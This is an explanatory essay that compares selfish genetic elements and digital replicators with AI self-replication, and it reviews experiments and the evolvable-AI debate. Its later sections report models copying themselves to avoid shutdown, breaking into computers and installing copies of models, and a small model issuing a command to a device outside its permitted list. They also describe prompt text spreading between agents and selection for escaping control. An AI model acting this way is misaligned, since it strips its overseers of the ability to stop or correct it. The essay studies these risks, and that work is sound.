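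It is also uncertain whether the driver caused the suppressors to spread. Chang and colleagues note that suppressors are common in Texas, where the driver is absent. The suppressors may have spread there for another reason, or they may remain from an earlier invasion.

### Drivers that last

Some strong drivers have persisted without suppressors. The hardest case for Scott and West's model is SR, an X chromosome found in the North American fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males that carry it have only daughters. SR is more than a million years old and makes up as much as 30 per cent of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico. Its frequencies across the United States have barely changed in 80 years. Researchers have surveyed the species repeatedly since the 1940s without finding a suppressor. Price and colleagues argue that the species can evolve suppressors, because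 one of its subspecies fully suppresses a younger driver.

Multiple mating by females also holds SR back, because SR males produce fewer sperm and do poorly when a female mates with several males. Females remate more often in the north, where SR is rare. In the laboratory, females evolved to remate more often when SR males were present. Genes elsewhere in the genome can therefore limit a driver's spread by changing behaviour, even if none of them stops the killing. In the models that Price and colleagues review, multiple mating alone would not keep SR at a steady frequency, but it could when combined with the harm SR does to females with two copies. These females have fewer than half as many offspring as other females.

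Similarly, the *t* haplotype has probably existed for more than a million years, and suppressors seem to be rare in wild mice. Manser and colleagues found that the haplotype declined over five and a half years among mice in a barn near Zurich, although females with one copy lived longer than those with none. Their simulations show that females mating with multiple males could explain the decline. If *t* males merely had fewer working sperm, the share of carriers would fall by only about 20 per cent even if every female mated with multiple males, so each of their remaining sperm must also compete poorly. The direct evidence for this comes from very few litters.

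Multiple mating may not be the whole explanation. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes a newer model that includes a range of ecological factors and also matches the frequencies measured in the wild.

The *wtf* genes have lasted much longer, though the family keeps changing. *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* (De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues, 2022) traces it back more than 100 million years. Some members have kept only the antidote, and *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry of the driver's antidote* describes one such gene. A driver gene can therefore give rise to its own suppressors. New versions of the poison probably escape old antidotes, which would let the family persist even though individual drivers do not last.

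### How linkage changes the contest

Leigh's argument works best for genes that recombine freely, because they get no lasting benefit from a driver elsewhere in the genome. Genes linked to the driver share its transmission advantage. A mutation that strengthens drive can therefore spread if it stays on the driver's chromosome, whereas a suppressor that stays there gains nothing, because it stops the advantage it would have shared.

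Drivers that kill sperm have at least two parts, one that attacks and one that protects, and these must be linked for the driver to work. Recombination can separate them and create what *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* calls "suicide chromosomes", which attack sperm but do not protect the sperm that carry them. Inversions, stretches of chromosome that have flipped, prevent this by blocking recombination. The *t* haplotype has several, and so does SR, where they keep more than 2,100 genes linked.

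Price and colleagues suggest that each time a suppressor of SR appeared, a mutation inside the inversions may have restored drive, until the system became too complex for one new mutation to disable. This would explain why young drivers have suppressors and some old ones don't, but nobody has identified the genes responsible for drive in SR. It is also unclear why the accumulated mutations would not decay once the suppressors they counter had disappeared.

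Linkage can also help suppressors of drive. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, modelled a driver that is harmful only in organisms with two copies, and compared suppressors at different places in the genome. A suppressor on the non-driving version of the chromosome, right beside the driver's site, stays with that version and so avoids the driver's harm. Few places are that close to the driver, whereas other chromosomes have many places where a suppressor could arise. A suppressor there benefits only because fewer of its carriers' offspring inherit the driver along with it, and this benefit is larger when drive is stronger.

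If the driver is passed to a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of offspring, a new suppressor on another chromosome is about 2δ times as likely to become established as one right beside the driver. In a species with n equal chromosomes and no recombination within them, suppression usually comes from other chromosomes if n is greater than 1 + 1/(2δ). Two chromosomes are enough if transmission is 90 per cent in both sexes, but more than 11 are needed if it is 52.5 per cent.

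Veller's formulas also show how weak drivers can survive. Suppose a driver is passed to 52.5 per cent of offspring and two copies reduce an organism's fitness by 10 per cent. A suppressor on another chromosome then spreads only if it reduces its carriers' fitness by less than about 0.13 per cent, whereas one linked to the rival chromosome can spread even if it reduces fitness by up to 2.5 per cent. Even a slight loss of fitness from suppression can therefore prevent suppressors of a weak driver from spreading at most places in the genome.

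Blocking recombination also hurts the driver, because harmful mutations accumulate in the inverted regions, as they do in *Buchnera*. Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*, link the inversions on *Segregation Distorter* chromosomes to such a buildup of mutations. In SR and the *t* haplotype, the harm to animals with two copies helps keep the driver from taking over. Biologists still cannot explain why SR has not decayed further in a million years.

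## Programs and AI models that copy themselves

Shortened *P* elements spread through a fly's genome using an enzyme that only intact elements make. Programs in simulated worlds have evolved a similar dependence. Each program is a string of symbols in a computer's memory, and it multiplies when something writes that string elsewhere. These programs are replicators in the full sense because an error in one copy passes to all of that copy's descendants.

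### Parasites in simulated worlds

Nils Aall Barricelli began the first known experiments of this kind in 1953, on a computer with about 5 kilobytes of memory. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how he placed numbers in a row of 512 cells and let each number copy itself to a new cell, so a 5 went five cells to the right and a −3 went three to the left. If a number landed in a cell that another number had just occupied, it made a second copy, at a distance set by the other number. Groups of numbers formed that could reproduce only together. Some groups could copy themselves only in the presence of a host group, which sometimes survived and sometimes died.

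The best-known digital parasites appeared in Tierra, a computer simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Ray wrote an ancestor program of 80 instructions and let it copy itself, with occasional random errors, until its descendants filled the memory. Tierra then deleted old and faulty programs to make room for new ones. A program could not overwrite its neighbours, but it could run their code. Soon a mutation produced a program of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying. It multiplied by running the copying code of longer programs nearby, and because it was short, each copy took less time to make. Some of the longer programs then evolved resistance. Others evolved to take the parasites' processing time and use it to copy themselves.

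Ray had to supply the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), which Ashford and colleagues summarise, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and co-workers started with random strings in a very simple programming language. They joined randomly chosen pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite any part of itself, and then separated the halves. They set no goal and rewarded nothing, but self-copying programs still appeared. A string that happens to write itself over its partner leaves two copies where there was one, so it can become common without any other reward.

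### Programs that steal energy

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) added a way for such programs to exploit each other. Its simulated world started with 16,384 programs, each 32 random bytes of machine code. Each round gave every program 24 units of energy and paired it with another. The two could read and overwrite each other's code, and running an instruction used one unit of energy. A program's chance of running the next instruction equalled its share of the pair's energy, so the program with more energy ran faster. Programs kept unused energy for later rounds.

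One of the available instructions took energy from the partner. The program that used it received 80 per cent of what the partner lost, and the rest disappeared. A self-copying program can be as short as 11 instructions, which leaves it 13 units of energy after copying. If a theft takes 16 units, a program gains or loses the following amounts of energy in a round.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
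|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program did better by stealing energy whatever its partner did, but two programs that stole from each other ended up with less energy than two that did not. Programs met at random and had no memory of earlier meetings. Standard models predict that stealing will take over under these conditions.

Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes, and energy theft stayed low whether the researchers fixed the size of a theft or let the programs evolve it. Jha and colleagues explain that when two programs that steal meet, they soon drain the energy they both need. They then run slowly, and a mutation is more likely to break them before they finish copying. Programs that do not steal build up reserves and run faster in later meetings. In one case the researchers traced, such a program stopped a thief partway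 through and overwrote it.

Jha and colleagues describe the programs that do not steal as "cooperative", but these programs cooperate only in the sense that they do not destroy energy. They still reproduce by overwriting their partners.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations for why thieves remained a minority. Thieves were still a minority in populations without mutation, so mutations breaking the code for stealing cannot be the whole explanation. Thieves also made up about a fifth of the population whatever share they received, from 25 to 95 per cent, which suggests that wastefulness was not what limited stealing. Stealing was held in check but not eliminated. The same experiment fits the starvation account imperfectly. Under that account, thieves should do worse as thefts get larger, but they made up 11 per cent of the population when each theft took 4 units and 30 per cent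 when it took 64.

Whether thieves can use stolen energy to copy themselves may matter more. In a simplified model, the program with more energy gets to copy itself. If energy is compared after the two programs interact, thieves take over because they can turn what they have just stolen into copies. If it is compared before they interact, the theft comes too late to help, and cooperators take over. The sterile bacteroids in pea nodules are in a similar position, since they can't turn anything they take into copies of themselves. When the timing of the comparison can also evolve, cooperators take over unless mutual stealing increases the total energy, and even then they keep a substantial share of the population.

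Random mixing caused more trouble when some places supplied much more energy than others. Under those conditions, well-mixed populations remained simple and short of energy, while programs that met only their immediate neighbours evolved more complex code and kept larger energy reserves. Neighbours are often copies of the same recent ancestor, so this result fits the model by Leeks and colleagues, in which relatedness is important. Programs that met only neighbours also did better when they had to solve sums to get energy. Most programs chose a joint task that rewarded both partners over a safer one that rewarded only themselves, and they solved the joint task more often when they met only neighbours.

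These results depend on every program being able to read and rewrite its partner. Jha and colleagues compare this to AI agents that share prompts, but note that many real systems restrict access to an agent's internal state.

### What people and software copy in an AI system

A language model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them. Each running copy is called an instance. To carry out tasks, an instance needs a surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness, that passes it instructions (its prompt) and lets it use tools such as a command line. Many agents also save notes for later sessions in memory files. Several parts of an AI system can therefore multiply separately, and different people or programs usually copy them.

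| What multiplies | Who usually makes the copies | What later copies inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, companies that host the model, and anyone who downloads released weights | The whole model, normally without errors |
| Fine-tuned variants | Developers and users who train existing weights further | The changes made by the extra training |
| Prompts | People who write, edit and share them, and increasingly agents | The wording, including any edits |
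| Memory files | The harness, or the agent itself | Notes from earlier sessions |
| Running instances | Software that starts them when a user or another program asks | The weights and prompt, but nothing learned in a session unless something saves it |

Computers copy files far more accurately than bacteria copy DNA, so most inherited differences among models come from changes that people make on purpose. For example, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes using a version of Google's Gemma 3 whose weights someone had rounded to 4 bits each. Rounding shrank the model to 768 megabytes, small enough for a cheap computer, and any copy of that file has the same rounded weights.

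An agent can copy a model only if it can obtain the weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and let customers send requests. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, point out that an agent built on such a model can copy its harness to another machine, but the copy still depends on the company's server. If the company turns off the server, both the original and the copy stop. Openly released weights can run on any computer with enough memory, without the company's server.

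Text can also spread between agents without any weights moving. TheNote's *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, run on a simulated group of six coding agents. A piece of text could get the agents to pass it on through the editable prompt files that carry information from one session to the next. The text is the replicator, and the agents are its hosts. Like Ray's 45-instruction parasite, the text contains no machinery for copying, so it relies on agents that can read and write files. Because it stays in the file, it can also persist in an agent's later sessions.

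### Whether a model can copy itself

Early tests divided self-replication into separate tasks. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests whose tasks include installing a model on other machines and setting up a way to control a network of copies. Agents attempt the tasks in a closed environment with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. A model that fails an essential task probably cannot replicate on its own. No task covers the whole process, however, so a model that passes every one might still fail to combine them.

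Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process of self-replication in 32 systems built from openly released models. They told each system to replicate itself but did not explain how. The system had to gain access to a second machine, move its weights and code there, install any missing software and start a working copy. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported that their own models could complete only a few of the component tasks, although these models generally scored higher on public benchmarks than the ones tested at Fudan.

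The researchers supplied much of what the systems needed. Each system had a command line and a harness that prompted it to plan several steps ahead. The second machine already had basic software installed, and both machines were virtual machines on the same physical server. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy's model and harness were running and answered requests. The copy did not have to make another copy, so these results show only one generation of replication.

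In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, reported a longer chain. According to the website The Slop, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on one high-end graphics processor, received a single instruction, then broke into computers in several countries and installed working copies of itself. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after three stages, while the last copy was still running.

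Palisade also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in some scenarios. However, only the Qwen models copied themselves. The OpenAI and Anthropic models couldn't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. In those tests, Qwen was the replicator and the stronger model supplied the machinery for copying it. Claude's high success rate shows that it can break into a computer and set up a model there, which is a serious ability, but not that it can copy itself.

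Palisade's test computers were also easy targets. Live in the Future reports that each ran a web application with a known kind of weakness and had a processor powerful enough to run the model. The harness approved every command automatically. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less alarming in a real company. In the same article, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says he thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The two statements are compatible because O'Reilly is describing the current results and Ladish is predicting what more capable models will do.

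### Cheap devices and small models

Most computers cannot run a large model, which limits where it could copy itself. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an October 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), examined whether cheap household devices would be enough. It found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Ordinary malware usually works only on systems its author planned for, but a model can read error messages and try something else on an unfamiliar device.

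The researchers also connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about 55 dollars each, and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. This shows that a group of very cheap devices can run a fairly large model. It doesn't show that the model could have got onto the boxes unaided, because the researchers installed it themselves.

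量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, reports that in a separate test of spread between devices, the researchers placed the first copy on a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an openly released model, then had to find the other devices, break into them, transfer the files and start a model on each. It reached all eight devices in four of five runs and seven in the fifth. Zhou and Freeman report that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete the process, while models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

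The researchers had removed some security measures, as Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes. The devices had an open debugging port that required no password. Saxton reports that the researchers therefore treat the result as an upper limit on how well the models would spread.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a more basic objection, that the test did not show self-replication because the model in control ran on another computer. The critics are right that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It spread Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that could run on the devices. If someone had turned off GLM-5.2, the installed models would have remained, but the test gives no reason to think they could have continued the chain. The test still shows that one model can carry out all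 the steps, but getting from this result to a self-sustaining replicator depends on small models becoming as capable as GLM-5.2.

Zhou and Freeman expect this to happen by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They estimate that copies on household devices might double in number every few days. With a doubling time of three days and no losses, one copy would become a million in about two months. But if enough copies were lost that each infected device infected fewer than one other on average, they would die out, as an infectious disease does. Stronger passwords would help, and so would monitoring home networks. Even a compressed model is several gigabytes, so a television box that repeatedly sends such files is easy to notice.

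Memory also limits which models a device can run. Saxton tried the 1-billion-parameter Gemma on a home-automation computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote quickly and followed simple rules, but when asked to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command. The 4-billion-parameter version would not fit in memory alongside the computer's normal work. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but it illustrates how many cheap devices can run a model that is still too weak to manage its own replication. The television boxes shared one model, which avoided the memory limit but ran more slowly.

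Researchers set up all of these replications and supplied the targets. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### Copying without an instruction to copy

A bacterium divides whenever conditions allow because selection has removed the lineages that did not. Language models have not gone through this selection, so a model can have all the skills needed to replicate and never use them unless a prompt or a goal gives it a reason to. Success at an assigned copying task is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would copy itself without being told to.

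In a separate test, Pan and colleagues gave systems a task unrelated to copying, in an environment that contained signs that people intended to shut the system down. In some cases, a system copied itself to another machine without being told to, apparently because it needed to keep running to reach its long-term goal. But the researchers had set up a long-term goal, a threat to that goal and a machine the system could copy itself to, and few ordinary tasks combine all three. In another of their tests, systems avoided shutdown because the researchers had told them to, so that test is evidence only that they are able to avoid it.

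Whether a model starts copying unprompted may also matter less than it seems. In Palisade's longest chain, people gave one instruction at the start, and the later copies continued without another. In effect, the copies inherited the instruction. Someone who wanted a model to spread would need to tell it only once, even if the model had no tendency to replicate on its own.

### Copying and evolving

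Replication alone does not produce evolution. If every copy is identical, the millionth is no better at spreading than the first. The tests described above left little opportunity for selection, because they moved exact copies of weights through a few machines and ended before different versions could compete.

The household-device study came closest in one experiment. When an instance of Qwen3.5-9B failed to set up a model on unfamiliar hardware, the harness started a new instance and gave it the previous one's notes on what had gone wrong. According to 量子位, the first generation succeeded 45 per cent of the time and later generations between 61 and 84 per cent. The weights did not change. When the researchers let the small model query a much stronger one, it did no better, apparently because it could not formulate useful queries.

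量子位 compares this to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The comparison is fair for inheritance, since each instance received what earlier ones had learned. But the experiment does not show natural selection, because the harness passed on good and bad notes alike, and instances with better notes did not produce more successors. The improvement came from accumulated learning. If models spread between devices by themselves and carried their notes with them, selection could also occur, because copies with more useful notes would reach more devices.

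Selection can also act on models that never copy themselves. People try many versions of a released model, download the ones they like, and train new versions from those, so some versions leave far more descendants than others. The same applies to prompts that people share and edit. In both cases people do the copying, much as a cell's enzymes copy mitochondrial DNA. A model can therefore be part of an evolving population even if it fails every test of self-replication. Researchers disagree about whether such a population would evolve selfish traits.

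## How far the biology applies to AI systems

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour AI systems over people. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. He expected competition among companies and among countries to supply all three. He thought the most successful AI systems would then be selfish and power-seeking, as evolved organisms often are.

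### Who decides what gets copied

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these conditions but argue that which traits evolve depends on who controls reproduction, not on the conditions. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated because people decide which models to build, release and withdraw.

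Domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI could be very dangerous if it became feral, meaning that AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers and money.

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made almost the same distinction in a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Ray's simulated world Tierra was an ecosystem in this sense, although its programs could not leave the simulation.

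The three authors doubt that people can keep AI in the first kind of scenario. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive people and escape. Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Evolving AI would not need to be cleverer than people to harm them, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without intelligence. The authors therefore want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

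In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a letter that the journal PNAS published in July 2026, Boudry answers the first point with chess programs, which have played better than any person for decades without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent with a command line can copy files and start other programs. The chess example does show that greater skill at one task need not bring a wish to dominate.

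The second point is sound biology. When some L1 transposons lost the stretch of DNA that the protein ZNF93 recognised, they escaped silencing and spread. But this kind of selection begins only when escaped variants leave descendants that inherit the means of escape, and no AI system is yet known to have started such a lineage. A milder version could already be operating inside AI companies. If developers discard every model that fails a safety test, they keep the safe models and any whose faults the test misses. This is an inference from how selection works, and the strength of the effect in practice is uncertain.

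### Breeding for one trait and getting another

Anyone can copy and alter a model with open weights, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that so many people choosing separately resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry replies that farming was never centralised either. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a common plan, and their varied tastes produced many kinds of dog. He argues that such variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If some users select models that evade filters or keep people hooked, he attributes the harm to those users' intentions, as with cigarettes.

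Selection need not be blind, but people who choose deliberately can still get traits they never wanted. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents received the same arithmetic problem. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid 500 for each wrong answer, so they had to get 80 per cent right to avoid losing money. In another, they paid 1 unit for each token they wrote, and wrong answers cost nothing.

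The software replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one that had a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. In a third set of runs, it replaced two agents at random in every round, so prompts changed without selection. The researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
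|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, an agent that wrote the average number of tokens from the first round would go bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that told the agent to stay silent survived, and the model got most of the sums wrong when it didn't write out its working. The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them the rules or their results. Rewording alone cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because it seemed to push prompts toward longer answers, though that rise was not statistically significant.

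Boudry could fairly call this domestication, since people wrote the payment rule and the software made every copy. Yet the agents those people bred were almost useless for arithmetic. Selecting stinkbug bacteria for the host's colour or speed likewise left the insects laying few eggs. The simulated market is an extreme case because nobody checked the answers, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task where longer working was already known to help. An agent that gives careless answers is also very different from one that seeks power.

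Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which compete partly on safety and can lose passengers after a disaster. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Passengers can see crashes, whereas the answers had no effect in the simulated market. Competition among AI companies is therefore most likely to improve traits that customers can observe and will pay for.

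The same distinction applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents use a language model to produce modified versions of themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce. That makes the system a breeder scenario, but it does not establish what happens to traits the tests do not measure.

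### The exchange of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the risk but answers that breeders have always worked this way, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

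The precedent is less comforting than it seems. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Because such a mistake hurt only a few people, growers could discover it and abandon the variety. A rare failure in a model that runs in many places at once might do far more damage before anyone noticed it.

The reply also cites the self-replication experiments at Fudan University and Palisade Research. These are better evidence that AI systems can copy themselves than that they are about to escape, and Müller and colleagues say only that such abilities make a move to uncontrolled evolution possible.

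Their broader argument is that when experts disagree and the worst outcome is the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst case. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology, citing opposition to nuclear power. But Boudry makes an exception for catastrophic risks and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides are closer on policy than they sound. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, raise a practical problem for both sides, which is that regulators cannot use the line between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines measurements that show when a system has crossed it.

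Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, but he expects an arms race rather than a disaster. He points out that defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Neither comparison is very reassuring. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as replicators without variation, so defenders have mostly succeeded against programs that do not evolve. And a host species can survive while suffering badly, as butterflies in Samoa did for more than a century with about one male for every hundred females.

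### Cancers that leave the body, and a merger of people and AI

All these authors treat people and AI as separate parties. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes how the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised the possibility in 2025 that people and AI might one day form a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they gave rise to complex cells.

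Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that people made AI, whereas the ancestor of the mitochondrion came from outside its host. Rainey uses transmissible cancers to show that a lineage can produce something that then evolves independently.

A cancer is a line of the body's own cells that multiplies at the body's expense. It normally dies with the body, along with any traits it has evolved. But in a few animals, living tumour cells pass from one individual to another and keep growing. Dogs transmit such a cancer mainly by mating and Tasmanian devils by biting, and several kinds spread among clams and other bivalves. The tumour in a newly infected dog descends from the cells of a dog that lived thousands of years ago, and its lineage has been accumulating mutations and undergoing selection ever since.

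A transmissible cancer has escaped the kinship and shared fate that make a body's cells cooperate, because it can move to another host whose cells are not closely related to it. The comparison with AI shows that producing a replicator does not give the producer lasting control over it, but it provides little evidence about how likely such an escape is. Cancers are common, but few are transmissible, partly because the immune system usually destroys another animal's cells. A tumour also starts with the ability to divide, which every cell inherits, whereas an AI model needs a computer and a program to copy it.

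Rainey considers three routes by which people and AI might become more closely joined. In the first, AI does not reproduce but persists and changes through retraining, as today's large systems do. It influences which people have children and how societies compete. In the second, AI lineages copy themselves and evolve, then form partnerships with people. The interests of people and AI could conflict, so the partnership would need something like the sanctions that legumes impose on root bacteria.

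On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey's 2023 paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a hypothetical society that gives each child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Families with more useful systems might then have more surviving children, and selection would act on people and AI as a unit. Selection does not act this way on the first route, because nothing made of both people and AI reproduces.

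Rainey argues that selection on a merged human-AI individual would favour whichever part best coordinated reproduction and development, regardless of which part had made the other. People could therefore end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

The argument is speculative, as Rainey says, and the third route looks remote. Selection can act on differences between families' AIs only if those differences last until the children grow up. A human generation takes decades, while an AI product may change several times a year. Companies also send the same update to millions of users, which would erase most differences between one family's AI and another's.

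A version involving businesses could move faster. Rainey suggests that a company might store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, which others could copy to start similar companies with new staff. Competition would favour the AI-run companies that spread best, and these companies would tend to keep employees who followed the system's decisions. Employees could still leave or have children without the company's permission, so they would be far less subordinate than mitochondria. But they might come to depend on such companies long before they lost those freedoms. In the model by Athreya and colleagues, dependence also evolves faster than joint reproduction.

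### The six questions applied to AI

The conditions that kept biological replicators subordinate all involve a host, and it is not obvious whether an AI system's host is a computer, the company that runs the model, human society, or something else. Most of what follows is inferred from biology rather than found by studying AI.

People download models and share altered versions, which Boudry and Friederich compare to horizontal transmission. They think this weakens natural selection, because developers borrow so freely that lines of descent become tangled. Their argument is plausible for whole models but less so for their parts. Bacteria of different species exchange plasmids, and one that carries antibiotic resistance can spread through all of them. A prompt or a piece of code could spread among unrelated AI systems in the same way. Stuff describes a related idea, that a language model might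 work out which functions it needs to survive and then find and add the code for them. Such sharing would be harmful mainly where the features that help code spread differ from those that help its users.

The variety of copies within a host matters less than one might expect, because high relatedness favours helping a host only if the host's success also helps the replicators spread. Exact copies of a model are fully related in the biologists' sense, but this gives them common interests with one another at most, and not automatically with the people who run them. Even cooperation among the copies is uncertain. The cells of a body work together because selection favoured genes that made them do so. AI models have no such history, and two copies with conflicting instructions may work against each other. Using one copy to check another is also unreliable, because identical copies may miss the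 same mistake.

A company that keeps its weights private also controls the machinery that copies them, much as a cell's nucleus holds the gene for the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA. The company loses that control once it releases the weights. The Hungarian biologists and Steels propose central control of reproduction, which would keep the copying machinery in human hands, but this control could not be complete for models people have already downloaded.

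*Buchnera* can no longer live outside aphids, partly because genes it did not use decayed. A stored AI model does not decay in this way. An exact copy will run just as well years later on any suitable machine, so time alone will not make it dependent on one host. AI systems do need people to supply electricity and replace broken chips, but they do not depend on particular people, and a model that one company deletes can continue to run at another. Cutting off the electricity would also hurt its other users.

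AI systems can change much faster than the laws and organisations that govern them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that evolving AI could also pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. In the model by Lynch and colleagues, a symbiont that varies quickly is more likely to exploit its host. But developers, unlike any host, can examine a model, retrain it and compare it with earlier versions they have kept. An aphid cannot read *Buchnera*'s genome, correct a faulty gene and put the bacterium back.

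This is probably the most important difference in people's favour. It is limited because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, developers understand little of what happens inside large models. A developer who finds a fault may also be unable to recall the copies that others already have, even if the next version can be corrected.

Selection between hosts does much to keep *Buchnera* useful, but it works only if there are many hosts and some of them fail. Competing companies can act as the hosts when the damage is limited, because a company that relies on a bad model loses customers and its rivals can learn from the mistake. If the harm affects human society as a whole, there is only one host, so people cannot rely on this kind of selection to protect them from the worst failures.

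### Whether endosymbiosis would bring peace

The biological cases don't support the conclusion that people and AI will live in lasting peace only if one becomes part of the other. Legumes and most of their root bacteria cooperate even though the plants don't inherit the bacteria. Mitochondria are inherited and have served their hosts for more than a billion years, but some mitochondrial genes destroy a plant's pollen, and some inherited *Wolbachia* strains kill their hosts' sons.

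The mitochondrion's ancestor lost its independence and nearly all its genes, so "peace" is also a misleading description of what happened to it. If people were the inner partner, the arrangement could last for a very long time and still be bad for them. And we can't tell from a merger that survives today how many earlier ones killed both partners.

### Training, drive and foresight

A comparison with meiotic drive is more useful. Suppose a developer uses one model to write or grade the training material for the next. If the older model favours material that gives its successor some trait, and the successor inherits the same bias, the trait can persist from model to model even if it harms the developer's aims. A meiotic driver similarly spreads by increasing its own transmission without helping the organism. The comparison would not hold if the successor inherited the trait but not the tendency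 to pass it on.

AI systems differ from genomes in what can stop a driver. A model has no equivalent of Leigh's "parliament of genes". Its weights normally pass to the next copy together, as if they were all linked, so no part of the model benefits from restraining another. Any suppressor has to come from outside, for example from developers who mix in training material from other sources or test the successor against an older version. The formula for how much harm a driver can do and still spread doesn't apply either, because it assumes that a fair process gives each gene a half share of the offspring, and training has no equivalent baseline.

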